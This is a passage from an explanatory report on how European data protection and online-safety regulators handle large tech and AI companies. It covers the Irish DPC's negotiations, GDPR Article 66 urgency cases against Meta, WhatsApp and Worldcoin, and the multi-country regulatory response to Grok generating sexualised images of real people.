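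The DPC opened an earlier inquiry in September 2024 into whether Google had carried out the required impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, a language model that Google has since replaced. The DPC did not list this case among the large cross-border inquiries that ended or reached a key stage in 2025.

Formal cases are slow partly because companies contest them at every stage. In 2018 someone asked Meta for a copy of information it held about them, and Meta refused. The DPC sent out a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court two months later. A regulator that expects such resistance has good reason to try negotiation first.

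### Is negotiation enough?

The DPC argues that prevention protects people better than punishment and lets it use its limited staff where they achieve the most. Its record partly supports this. Meta delayed its plan until it had revised it, LinkedIn used less data, and several companies did not use private messages. The changes applied across the EU, so the Portuguese authority, for example, didn't have to negotiate them again for people in Portugal. Negotiation also suits fast-changing AI products better than a seven-year inquiry.

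Supervision, however, gives the other European authorities much less influence, because it produces no draft decision for them to object to. They can only offer feedback, which the DPC is free to reject. Someone who thinks the DPC asked for too little also has no decision to appeal, although a consumer group can still sue the company, as happened in Cologne. The lack of draft decisions may help explain why the authorities had so few formal disputes in 2024 and 2025, since the DPC was handling the most contested AI questions through supervision.

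Another problem is that the DPC relies heavily on what companies tell it. During the DPC's inquiry into TikTok's data transfers, TikTok maintained that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had stored some there, which it had discovered itself two months earlier. If a company can give wrong information throughout a formal inquiry, it can surely do so in voluntary talks. Only the DPC and the company know the details of most commitments, so a researcher or journalist who came across a breach might not recognise it.

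Critics such as noyb object more fundamentally that the DPC is negotiating the details of something that may be illegal. If training on people's posts requires their consent, a better objection form would not make it lawful without that consent. The Cologne court's preliminary view favours Meta on this point, but the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled, and lawmakers may change the rules before it does. *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), in The Irish Times, quotes noyb's founder, Max Schrems, warning in September 2026 that under new EU proposals everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use".

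Critics also doubt the DPC's independence from the companies it negotiates with. After Niamh Sweeney's appointment, noyb objected that a former Meta lobbyist would now help to regulate Meta, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to the European Commission. Sweeney's past can't explain the lenient parts of the Meta agreement, because the DPC reached it months before her appointment. Technology companies may also find it harder to mislead someone who has worked inside one. But confidential negotiations make such suspicions hard to dispel, whereas a formal decision sets out reasons that readers can check for favouritism. The public does not know whether Meta was involved in the agreements of December 2026.

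The DPC could answer much of this criticism by publishing its recommendations, the company's response and the follow-up report for each major product, with trade secrets removed. Companies might then tell the DPC less in advance, which would matter because they start more than two-fifths of their conversations with it. If the DPC published only after the launch, companies would have less to fear, and outsiders could still compare what a company promised with what its product does.

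## Urgency procedures against a company that has a lead authority

A concerned authority that disagrees with how Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles a company can object only once there is a draft decision, and there is no draft while the DPC is still negotiating or investigating. Article 66 of the GDPR lets the other authority act without waiting for a draft. It can impose a temporary measure in its own country and then ask the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to order a final one for the whole of Europe. By the end of 2025, the EDPB had ruled on only two such requests, rejecting one from Hamburg and granting one from Norway.

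### The steps in Article 66

1. A concerned authority concludes that the circumstances are exceptional and that it urgently needs to protect people's rights and freedoms.
2. It adopts a provisional measure, such as a ban. The measure applies only in its own country and lasts three months at most. The authority must promptly send it, with reasons, to the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the European Commission.
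3. If the authority thinks that final measures are urgent too, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision.
4. The EDPB decides within two weeks by a simple majority, whereas an ordinary dispute normally takes two thirds.
5. If the EDPB orders final measures, the lead authority has to adopt them.

The third step is much harder for the authority than the first, because it has to convince most of its counterparts. At the first step it decides for itself whether the case is urgent, and only a national court can stop it.

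The two weeks start only when the EDPB's chair and the requesting authority agree that the file is complete, according to *Hurtig bindende afgørelse 01/2023* (2023), the Danish text of the EDPB's decision on Norway's request. Hamburg waited 35 days from its request to the vote, and Norway 31. An authority that wants no gap between its own ban and a European one therefore has to send its request well before the midpoint of its three months, because the lead authority also needs time to act on the decision.

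Under Article 61, one authority can formally ask another for assistance, and the other has a month to respond. If it fails to provide the required information in that time, the law presumes urgency, and the first authority may act in its own country without having to prove it. A similar rule covers joint operations. The presumption helps against a lead authority that stays silent, but it may not apply to one that replies on time but refuses to act.

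Article 66 also lets any authority go straight to the EDPB if the competent authority has failed to take appropriate measures and there is an urgent need to act. Hamburg and Norway both imposed a ban in their own territory first.

### The Facebook Belgium ruling

Belgium's data protection authority tried to avoid the lead authority by going to court. In September 2015, the head of its predecessor sued Facebook in Brussels for tracking people across other websites, including those without a Facebook account. When the GDPR began to apply in 2018, the DPC became Facebook's lead authority, and Facebook argued that the Belgians could no longer pursue the case.

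The EU's highest court ruled in June 2021 that the lead authority is competent as a general rule, and that another authority may bring such a case only if the GDPR gives it competence in that instance and it follows the cooperation procedures (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-645/19 Facebook Ireland and Others*, 2021).

The two main exceptions are local cases and the urgency procedure. A case is local if it concerns only an establishment in the authority's country or substantially affects only people there. Even then, the lead authority has three weeks to decide whether to take it over. A complaint about how a company trains a chatbot will rarely count as local, because the company trains one model on data from people in many countries. An authority that wants to act on such a complaint itself will therefore usually need the urgency procedure.

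The ruling was less restrictive about which companies an authority can pursue once it has competence. Woods (2021) explains that Facebook's Irish company alone decided how to use Europeans' data, while Facebook Belgium sold advertising and lobbied the EU institutions. The Court allowed action against either company, which is useful because a local subsidiary has money in the authority's own country. Norway later addressed its ban to both Meta's Irish company and Facebook Norway.

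The Court also warned that a lead authority can't refuse to cooperate with the others. But if it is merely slow, the others have little recourse besides Article 66. The result is understandable, because the one-stop-shop would have meant very little if every authority could sue in its own courts whenever it liked. But it makes the other authorities rely heavily on a procedure that the GDPR reserves for exceptional circumstances.

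### Hamburg and WhatsApp, 2021

In January 2021 WhatsApp announced new terms of service, and many users feared that it would share more of their data with its parent company, Facebook. In April, Hamburg's data protection authority, which deals with Facebook's German office, moved to stop any such sharing. In *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook*, Meyer (2021) saw the move as a sign that other European regulators were losing patience with Ireland.

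On 10 May Hamburg banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, and on 7 June it asked the EDPB for final measures, according to Allen & Overy's *EDPB's first urgent binding decision*. The EDPB rejected the request on 12 July by 17 votes to three, with two abstentions (minutes of the EDPB's *52nd Plenary meeting* (2021)).

Hamburg had to prove both an infringement and urgency, and the EDPB found that it had proved neither. Hamburg had named five purposes for which it believed Facebook was using WhatsApp data. The EDPB (2021) thought it highly likely that Facebook was already using the data on its own account for two of them, security and product improvement. However, WhatsApp's notices to users, the companies' written commitments and their submissions were full of contradictions, so the EDPB could not be certain. For the other purposes, including marketing,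 it could not establish whether Facebook had started using the data.

This result is uncomfortable because the companies benefited from the confusion in their own documents. The best defence of it is that Hamburg had asked for final measures. A strong suspicion may justify a temporary ban, but a final ban would have skipped the investigation.

Hamburg's case for urgency failed for two reasons. It had not shown that the DPC had left a formal request for assistance unanswered, so urgency could not be presumed. The new terms also had much the same problems as the old ones, so the EDPB did not accept that adopting them made the matter urgent. An authority that has tolerated a practice for years will find it hard to argue that stopping the practice is urgent.

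The EDPB instead asked the DPC to investigate, as a priority, whether Facebook was combining WhatsApp users' data with other data and whether it had a legal ground for doing so. Hamburg's ban could last only until August.

### Norway and Meta's advertising, 2023

Norway's authority started from a much stronger position. In December 2022, after the EDPB had overruled the DPC's draft decisions, the DPC found that Meta could not use its contract with users as the legal ground for behavioural advertising, which is chosen by tracking what people do. It gave Meta three months to comply. On 5 April 2023, the day the deadline expired, Meta switched to "legitimate interest" as its legal ground for most of this advertising and went on tracking people.

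The DPC gave no view on whether this was enough. According to the EDPB, it sent Meta's compliance reports to the other authorities and asked for their views. Austria replied that legitimate interest could not justify the advertising, and Hamburg thought that only consent could. The Dutch authority rejected all three parts of Meta's argument and urged the DPC to act quickly to end the unlawful use of millions of people's data. The DPC said that the authorities would assess compliance together and that it would not issue a new draft decision, so the others had no draft to object to.

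Norway at first deferred to the DPC and in April declined a meeting with Meta because the DPC was in charge. On 5 May it sent the DPC a formal request for assistance through the authorities' shared database, asking for a temporary ban on Meta's use of legitimate interest for behavioural advertising. The request started the one-month period after which the law presumes urgency.

On 14 July Norway imposed its own ban, to take effect on 4 August. Meta did not comply, and from 14 August it faced a fine of one million kroner (about €87,000) a day, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Meta paying a daily penalty in Norway for unlawful behavioural advertising*. Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the ban, but the court refused on 6 September, according to JURIST's *Norway court upholds ban on Meta Platforms’ behavioral marketing* (2023).

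The fines came to roughly €7 million if they ran until three months after the ban took effect. Meta reported worldwide revenue of about $135 billion for 2023, so it took in the equivalent of a day's fine in less than half a minute, and the fines alone can hardly have moved the company. A ban covering all of Europe was a far greater threat, and Norway asked the EDPB for one on 26 September.

The EDPB agreed on 27 October. It found that Meta was still breaking the GDPR and disobeying the DPC's orders of December 2022, and that people would suffer "serious and irreparable harm" without final measures (EDPB (2023)). It added that urgency was legally presumed anyway, because the DPC had not dealt with Norway's formal request in time. According to Advanced Television's *EDPB urgent binding decision on Meta* (2023), the EDPB gave the DPC two weeks to ban the practice across the European Economic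 Area (EEA, the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), with the ban to take effect a week after the DPC notified Meta. The DPC adopted the ban on 10 November, meeting the deadline.

Norway isn't an EU member and has no vote on the EDPB, yet it obtained a ban covering about 30 countries a little over six months after its formal request. No other concerned authority has obtained a similar result against a company with a lead authority.

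The ban ruled out contract and legitimate interest as legal grounds for behavioural advertising, but still allowed it with users' consent. Before the EDPB published its decision, Meta announced a paid subscription without advertisements (National Law Review, *Irish DPA to Ban Meta from Processing Personal Data for Behavioral Advertising*, 2023). Users could pay or agree to tracking. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over this choice under another law, the Digital Markets Act.

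The International Center for Law & Economics' *Norwegian Decision Banning Behavioral Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* calls Norway's ban a misuse of the Article 66 urgency procedure. It also argues that Norway misread the judgment it relied on, in which the Court of Justice had doubted, on 4 July 2023, that Meta could justify personalised advertising without consent. The objection about urgency has some force, since Facebook had shown people such advertisements for many years and the EDPB had treated the age of the problem as a reason against urgency in Hamburg's case. But Meta was by now under an order to stop, and the deadline had passed. If ignoring an order for months didn't count as urgent, a company would benefit each time it changed its legal basis.

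Meta might also contest an urgent decision directly. In February 2026 the EU's highest court let WhatsApp challenge an ordinary binding decision because the decision left the DPC no discretion (Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026)). The same reasoning should apply to an urgent decision, which left the DPC no more discretion.

### Spain and Worldcoin, 2024

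Worldcoin offered people cryptocurrency if they let a metal sphere scan their irises. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had its European base in Bavaria. The Bavarian data protection authority was therefore the lead, and it had been investigating since 2023. Meanwhile, scanning continued in Spanish shopping centres, and the Spanish authority received complaints that Worldcoin gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent.

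In March 2024 Spain used Article 66 to order the company to stop collecting data there and to block the data it already had, which meant keeping them but not using them. Iris scans are unusually sensitive because people can't change their irises if the data leak. The company asked Spain's National High Court to suspend the order, but the court refused within days. It gave priority to the public interest in protecting the data and noted that the company could be compensated if the order turned out to be wrong.

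Spain never asked the EDPB for a final measure. In June, as the three months were running out, the company promised to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until Bavaria decided, whichever came first. Bavaria decided in December 2024 and ordered the company to delete certain data and offer a proper deletion procedure. The company appealed.

| | Hamburg, 2021 | Norway, 2023 | Spain, 2024 |
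|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional ban | 10 May | 14 July | March |
| Main evidence | Unclear new terms and suspected data sharing | Breach of an existing order | Complaints and the sensitivity of iris scans |
| Who tested the urgency | EDPB | Oslo court and EDPB | Spanish court |
| What the lead authority was doing | Looking into related matters | Had missed the deadline for a formal request | Investigating |
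| Result | No final measures; request to investigate | Ban across the EEA | Company stayed away until the lead authority decided |

Spain imposed a three-month measure on Worldcoin. Spain's regulator had no prior finding against the company, and the lead authority was not inactive, so the EDPB might well have refused a final ban. The three-month measure was enough because Worldcoin had to send staff and equipment to shopping centres, so it couldn't easily defy the local regulator. It is easier for a chatbot provider to carry on despite an order, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

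### Ireland's court case against X

A lead authority sometimes needs to act urgently too. In May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, but it gave users no way to opt out until July. In early August the DPC asked the Irish High Court to order X to stop. It applied under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets the court suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of data if there is an urgent need. The DPC had never used this power before, and it said that no lead authority in Europe had taken such a step.

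On 8 August, within days of the application, X undertook to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made the undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case.

This was the fastest of these cases. X's European company is Irish, so an Irish court could deal with the data of everyone in the EU and EEA at once. The DPC did not need a vote, and its powers were not limited to three months or to Ireland. The authorities most likely to want urgent powers are those that think the lead authority is too slow, but the GDPR's urgency procedure gives them weaker powers than the DPC had here.

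X's undertaking covered less than three months of posts, and the court never ruled on whether X had broken the law. The DPC's announcements did not mention withdrawing or retraining any model that had already been trained on the posts. That August, noyb complained to nine authorities and asked for urgency procedures because it thought the DPC had addressed X's safeguards but not whether the training itself was legal. The DPC did not open a formal inquiry into that question until April 2025.

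### Hamburg, Cologne and Meta AI, 2025

Hamburg opened another urgency procedure under Article 66 in May 2025, when Meta was about to train its AI on Europeans' public posts after more than a year of talks with the DPC. The procedure was meant to keep the data of people in Germany out of the training for three months. At about the same time, the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. It didn't need Article 66, because the one-stop-shop divides cases among data protection authorities and doesn't stop courts from hearing claims by others.

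The Cologne court refused the injunction on 23 May. Its examination was preliminary, as always in such proceedings, but it did consider whether the training was lawful. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training the model and could not achieve its goal equally well by less intrusive means. Against users' rights, it weighed the fact that Meta used only public posts, that users could object or make their posts private, and that Meta had taken steps to remove identifying details. It also noted that the DPC shared its view, had not tried to stop Meta, and planned to monitor the training.

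Four days later, on the day training was due to start, Hamburg dropped its procedure. It noted that the European authorities were going to evaluate Meta's training together, and concluded that a separate urgency procedure for Germany was not the right way to settle their disagreements.

Hamburg's retreat makes sense given its defeat in 2021. It could have imposed a three-month ban, but it would then have had to persuade the EDPB that the training was clearly unlawful. The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 had not settled that question, and a German court had just ruled in Meta's favor. The DPC could also show that it had reviewed the plan, consulted the other authorities and obtained changes.

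In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a later application by a Dutch foundation against the same training because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency.

### What made the difference

Norway succeeded mainly because the DPC had already decided the hard legal question, finding in December 2022 that Meta had broken the law. Meta's own compliance reports showed what it was doing when Norway acted. Hamburg had no such finding in either of its cases and had to establish the facts and the law within a few weeks. The first decision on a new practice therefore matters more than the fine attached to it. If the DPC finds in its inquiry into X that training on public posts was unlawful, another authority could use that finding against the next company much as Norway did.

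The lead authority's inactivity also matters, but an authority needs to document it. Hamburg and Norway were both dissatisfied with the DPC, but only Norway could point to a formal request and a missed deadline. Such a request takes little effort, so an authority worried about a planned AI product could send one on the day it hears of the plan and know a month later whether it could rely on the presumption of urgency. The EDPB also found urgency on other grounds in Norway's case, so the missed deadline may not have been decisive.

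It also helps if an urgent order can be reversed. Meta could stop behavioural advertising in Norway and resume it if it won in court, and Worldcoin could return to the shopping centres. A judge or board with little time can order such a pause without doing much damage if the order proves mistaken.

Two EDPB decisions are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Norway had all three in its favour, so its success doesn't show whether two would have been enough.

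### Training and dangerous capabilities

The legal test requires harm that is urgent and hard to repair, and training on people's data fits it well. Once a company has trained a model, banning further use of the data doesn't remove what the model has learned. The authority could order the company to delete the model, but deletion would be just as hard to undo if the authority turned out to be wrong, and it would fit poorly with a procedure for three-month measures.

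Regulators should therefore act before training starts, when a pause delays the company by some weeks and protects the data completely. But this is also when the evidence is weakest. The EDPB rejected Hamburg's request in 2021 partly because nobody could establish whether Facebook had started using the data for some purposes or soon would. An AI company's training plans are at least as hard to see from outside, unless the company announces them.

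For example, a company might announce on 1 March that it will start training on 1 May, and a concerned authority might send the lead authority a formal request the next day. If the lead authority hasn't answered by 2 April, the concerned authority can presume urgency, impose a ban in mid-April, before training starts, and ask the EDPB for a final measure, which it might get in late May. If the lead authority does answer, the concerned authority has to prove the urgency itself. Even with the presumption, it has to show the EDPB that training which hasn't happened yet would be unlawful.

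A national authority's ban would also apply only in its own country. If Hamburg had gone ahead in 2025, Meta could have left out the posts of people in Germany and trained the same model on everyone else's. The ban would have kept the data of people in Germany out of the model for three months. That would still have been a success for a data protection authority, whose task is to protect those people's data.

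A three-month ban in one country would do almost nothing against a dangerous capability, even if Article 66 covered such dangers, because attackers elsewhere could still use the model. An order that makes the company change or withdraw the model everywhere might help. The DPC came closest to this with X because it could go to court in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters, but the result covered only European data. The Irish ban came 189 days after Norway's formal request, even though the EDPB had already settled the main legal question. Attackers with access to a new model would need far less time to start using it.

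## One AI product under many regulators: the Grok image investigations

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could alter photos of real people by sending the chatbot Grok a short text prompt. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and the results appeared publicly on X. Online safety regulators, data protection authorities, prosecutors and governments all had some power to respond. Because they faced the same product in the same weeks, readers can compare what each kind of power achieved and how quickly.

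### How many images

Most accounts repeat an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Jahangir reports that the CCDH estimated Grok had produced more than three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including over 23,000 that seemed to show children. The CCDH extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account had posted on X. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of apparent children, each representing about 230 images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

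*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the finding when it refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because the figure is a central estimate and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition. The total of three million has a much smaller sampling error, but it includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, which many countries do not forbid. A sample of finished images also can't show whether the people in them consented.

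Even a tenth of the estimated total would be far too many images for a regulator to handle one by one, so the useful remedy was to change the tool that made them.

### What each authority did

| Authority | Legal basis | Main early measure (2026) | Response by X or xAI | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT ministry | Rules protecting platforms from liability for users' posts | Warning in January | Blocked over 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts | Officials dissatisfied (January) |
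| Indonesia, communications ministry | Content and registration rules | Block on 10 January | Promised better moderation | Block lifted on conditions (February) |
| Malaysia, communications regulator | Communications law | Block on 11 January | Added safety measures | Access restored (January) |
| UK, Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Investigation on 12 January | Said it had stopped Grok's account from making intimate images | Open, no provisional finding (October) |
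| California, attorney general | State law | Investigation on 14 January | Announced restrictions the same day | Demanded that xAI stop (January) |
| European Commission | DSA | Proceedings on 26 January | Had already changed the feature | Undecided (December) |
| France, Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Search of X's Paris offices in February | Had already changed the feature | Investigating (March) |
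| UK, Information Commissioner | Data protection law | Investigation on 3 February | Had already changed the feature | Investigating (February) |
| Ireland, DPC | GDPR | Inquiry announced on 17 February | Had already changed the feature | Investigating (February) |

Brazilian authorities gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from producing fake sexualised images. Canada's Privacy Commissioner extended an existing investigation of X to cover the images and xAI. Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked X for information about its safeguards but had not opened formal proceedings by late January.

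These authorities are investigating different legal questions, so X could be found to comply with one law and breach another. Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is investigating how X used the personal data of people in the images, including children. According to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*, this includes whether X had a lawful basis, built data protection into the design and carried out an impact assessment. The Canadian case is largely about consent.

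The laws also cover different companies. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Under the Online Safety Act, an image that a user shares on X counts as user content whether a person or a model made it. But the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. The Canadian Commissioner could investigate xAI directly because privacy law applies to the use of personal data.

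### What made X change the feature

X first limited image creation to paying subscribers. A politician from Ireland's Labour Party objected in a letter to the Commission that this did "not effectively mitigate the underlying risk" (Labour Party, *Letter to the Commission X ban*, 2026). On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ofcom (2026) called this a "welcome development" the next day but kept its investigation open.

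Several authorities had put pressure on X before its announcement. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom contacted the company on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. The Commission, the Information Commissioner and the DPC opened their formal cases only after the announcement, so those cases can't have caused it.

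Informal contact may have contributed. DPC deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said the authority had been talking to X since the first media reports, according to the Law Society Gazette's *DPC launches probe into X's Grok images* (2026). Before opening proceedings, the Commission had also ordered X to keep documents about Grok.

The regulators' influence is hard to separate from that of bad publicity, because the same news reports produced both. Pressure from Apple and Google, which distribute the X and Grok apps, may also have mattered. The best clue is X's announcement of 14 January, which made some of the restrictions depend on whether the images were illegal in the user's country. A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to do that, so legal risk probably shaped the restrictions, even if publicity prompted them.

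Publicity may even have appealed to X. Vergnolle cites a March 2026 Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected X's owner, Elon Musk, of encouraging the controversy to inflate the company's value. If the prosecutors are right, public outrage alone would have been a poor deterrent.

X's announcement does not prove that the restrictions worked. Ofcom planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, with researchers using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, gives no results from these tests.

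The case page describes one change that clearly came from the formal investigation, but it had little to do with Grok. Ofcom found that accounts without age verification could in certain circumstances still see pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken the law, and focused on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

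### Where the restrictions applied

X's January restriction on editing photos applied worldwide to everyone who used Grok's account on X. That month X also announced a restriction on generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only for places where such images were illegal.

Ofcom sought protection only for people in the UK. When it opened the investigation, it said that platforms could provide this without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the same content, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. This limit is sensible when the harm comes from seeing a post, because X can hide the post from users in the UK and leave it up for everyone else.

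Restricting by location works badly for intimate images because the main victim is the person in the picture. If a man in a country with no law against such images uploads a photo of a woman in Leeds, a restriction based on his location would let him make the image. Hiding it from British users would not stop his friends, or the woman's relatives abroad, from seeing it. To protect her, X would have to apply the law of her country, but it can't tell from a photo where she lives. Clearview made a similar argument about French faces to explain why it could not comply with a national order. For intimate images, this difficulty is a good reason to apply the restriction worldwide.

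### How the Commission takes over a case

When the Commission opens DSA proceedings against one of the largest platforms, national regulators lose the power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches. This rule is in Article 66 of the DSA, not to be confused with Article 66 of the GDPR, which sets out an urgency procedure. Under the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission must inform the national regulators, who must pass on any information they hold about the case "without undue delay". The Commission can ask them to use their investigative powers on its behalf. A board of national regulators comments on the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of these comments.

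On 26 January the Commission opened its case on the risks of building Grok into X. One official told The Irish Times that it would look at all of Grok's features on X (*European Commission opens investigation into Grok’s ‘nudification’ feature*, 2026). Ireland's online safety regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, helped prepare the case and is formally associated with it, because X's European company is Irish.

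The takeover rule changed little here because the Irish regulator already had no power to enforce the duties at issue. The Commission's announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, lists suspected breaches of Articles 34, 35 and 42, which only the Commission can enforce. These articles require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report to the Commission before adding a feature that critically affects those risks. The takeover rule matters more for ordinary DSA duties, such as handling users' reports of illegal posts, which the Commission has been investigating at X since December 2023.

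The rule also does not restrict enforcement of other laws. The DPC opened its GDPR inquiry three weeks after the Commission opened its case, and French prosecutors could continue their own investigation.

The DSA avoids the problem that undid Italy's fine against OpenAI. Jurisdiction over that case passed from the Garante to Ireland partway through, and a court confirmed this only after the Garante had finished its work. When the Commission opens a case under the DSA, national regulators know that day that they must stop. But if the Commission is then slow, none of them can use the DSA to step in.

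### Why X faced no interim order

The Commission could have ordered X to restrict Grok while it investigated. Article 70 of the DSA allows interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to a platform's users and an initial look at the evidence suggests that the platform broke the law. The measures last for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. The Commission can fine a company that disobeys and also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

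Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called for Grok's suspension on 16 January, according to *EU lawmaker slams European Commission's inaction over Grok’s illegal nudity* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Maria Walsh, another member, repeated the demand in *European Commission should suspend Grok during investigation* after the Commission opened its case. Vergnolle's account of the case on 3 December mentions no interim order, which the DSA would have required the Commission to publish.

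The Commission's announcement suggests that one reason was X's change in mid-January, which had weakened the case for urgency. The Commission said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". The day after the announcement, Armangau and Mc Mahon (2026), in *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*, described the image feature as "now-modified".

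This can't explain the first half of January, when the need was greatest. The Commission can order interim measures only within proceedings, and it had not opened any about Grok. DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) cites a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the office of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had delayed the case during a tariff dispute with the United States over Greenland. If so, trade politics delayed the proceedings that the Commission needed to order interim measures.

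The Commission also faced legal difficulties. According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, it had no direct authority over AI systems at the time and had to build its case on Grok's integration into X. X might also have argued that Article 70 protects the "recipients of the service", and that a woman whose photo was copied from another website may never have used X. That argument would have failed for many victims, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, who posted on X about what Grok had done to her. The Commission was already familiar with the subject, having sent X questions about Grok in September 2025.

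In another case in 2026, the Commission did order interim measures over AI, but to protect competition. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta had to restore rival AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp for up to three years while the investigation continued. Meta had replaced its original ban with fees that, in the Commission's view, still kept rivals out, so the Commission had an obvious restriction to lift. An order against X would mostly have required the company to keep doing what it said it was already doing.

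An interim order would still have been useful because X adopted its restrictions voluntarily and can loosen them. The order would have made them binding until the case ended. The Commission could also accept formal commitments from X under Article 71, which would be similarly binding.

A block was much less likely in Europe than in Malaysia or Indonesia. Under the DSA, the Commission can seek a block only after it has exhausted its other powers, and only if the breach is still causing serious harm. It then asks the regulator in the company's EU home country, here Ireland, to act under national procedures that involve a court. Ofcom would also need a court order, and it signalled caution about blocking when it opened its case, according to *X under formal UK probe over Grok's sexualized images* (Figueiredo, 2026). These safeguards protect the many people who use X for lawful purposes, but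 they also mean a threat to block it is not very credible in the first weeks of a scandal.

### Quick pressure and slow decisions

The response to Grok was fast by the standards of the data protection cases. X announced its main restrictions nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, while Norway took 189 days to get a European ban on Meta's advertising. Having many regulators probably helped, because the Commission's delay did not hold up Ofcom, Malaysia or Indonesia.

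By December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would let X respond before a final decision, but it planned another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

The Commission's record suggests that a decision on Grok will take a long time. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million over part of that case two years later. At that pace, it would decide on Grok around the beginning of 2028. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 but did not issue preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

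Meanwhile, the Commission has fined the online shop Temu €200 million and issued preliminary findings against Meta, TikTok and four pornography sites (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). In several of these cases it criticised companies for weak risk assessments, and risk assessment is also the main question in the Grok case.

A decision on that question would matter to other platforms too. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok, though X had been building it into the platform since 2024. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, other very large platforms will know that they must assess the risks of any chatbot they add, which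 they could not learn from X's January restrictions.

They also don't show how X and xAI came to release the feature. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and by the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A regulator that can demand documents and interview staff could establish whether anybody had tested the feature for this kind of abuse. A company can switch off a feature under pressure without having to disclose whether it did such testing.

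General rules have arrived faster than decisions on X. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A new EU ban on AI tools that make such images took effect in December. Lawmakers approved the ban before the Commission decided whether X had broken the earlier rules. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing existing ones.

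On balance, overlapping powers worked well for stopping the most visible abuse but not for establishing who was at fault. That success may not carry over to other AI risks, because Grok's images appeared on a public platform, where journalists and campaigners could count them and victims could recognise themselves. If a model were helping people plan cyberattacks in private chats, there might be no public evidence to prompt a dozen regulators to act at once. Authorities would then depend much more on risk assessments and formal investigations, which have so far been slow.

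### How far the regulators worked together

The clearest joint action took place within a single country, Brazil. Its consumer protection agency, data protection authority and federal prosecutors issued a joint statement with one deadline, so xAI could not exploit differences between them. In the EU, the Commission and the Irish regulator worked together under the DSA's procedure.

Cooperation between countries was looser. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network, whose members include Ofcom, has no enforcement powers. In January 2026, when Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán chaired it, the network published shared principles for checking users' ages and warned against "regulatory forum shopping". An Ofcom spokesperson told Jahangir that members cooperate as far as their national laws and limits on sharing information allow. Australia's eSafety Commissioner said it was in close contact with other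 regulators about Grok, but none of the regulators Jahangir asked would give details.

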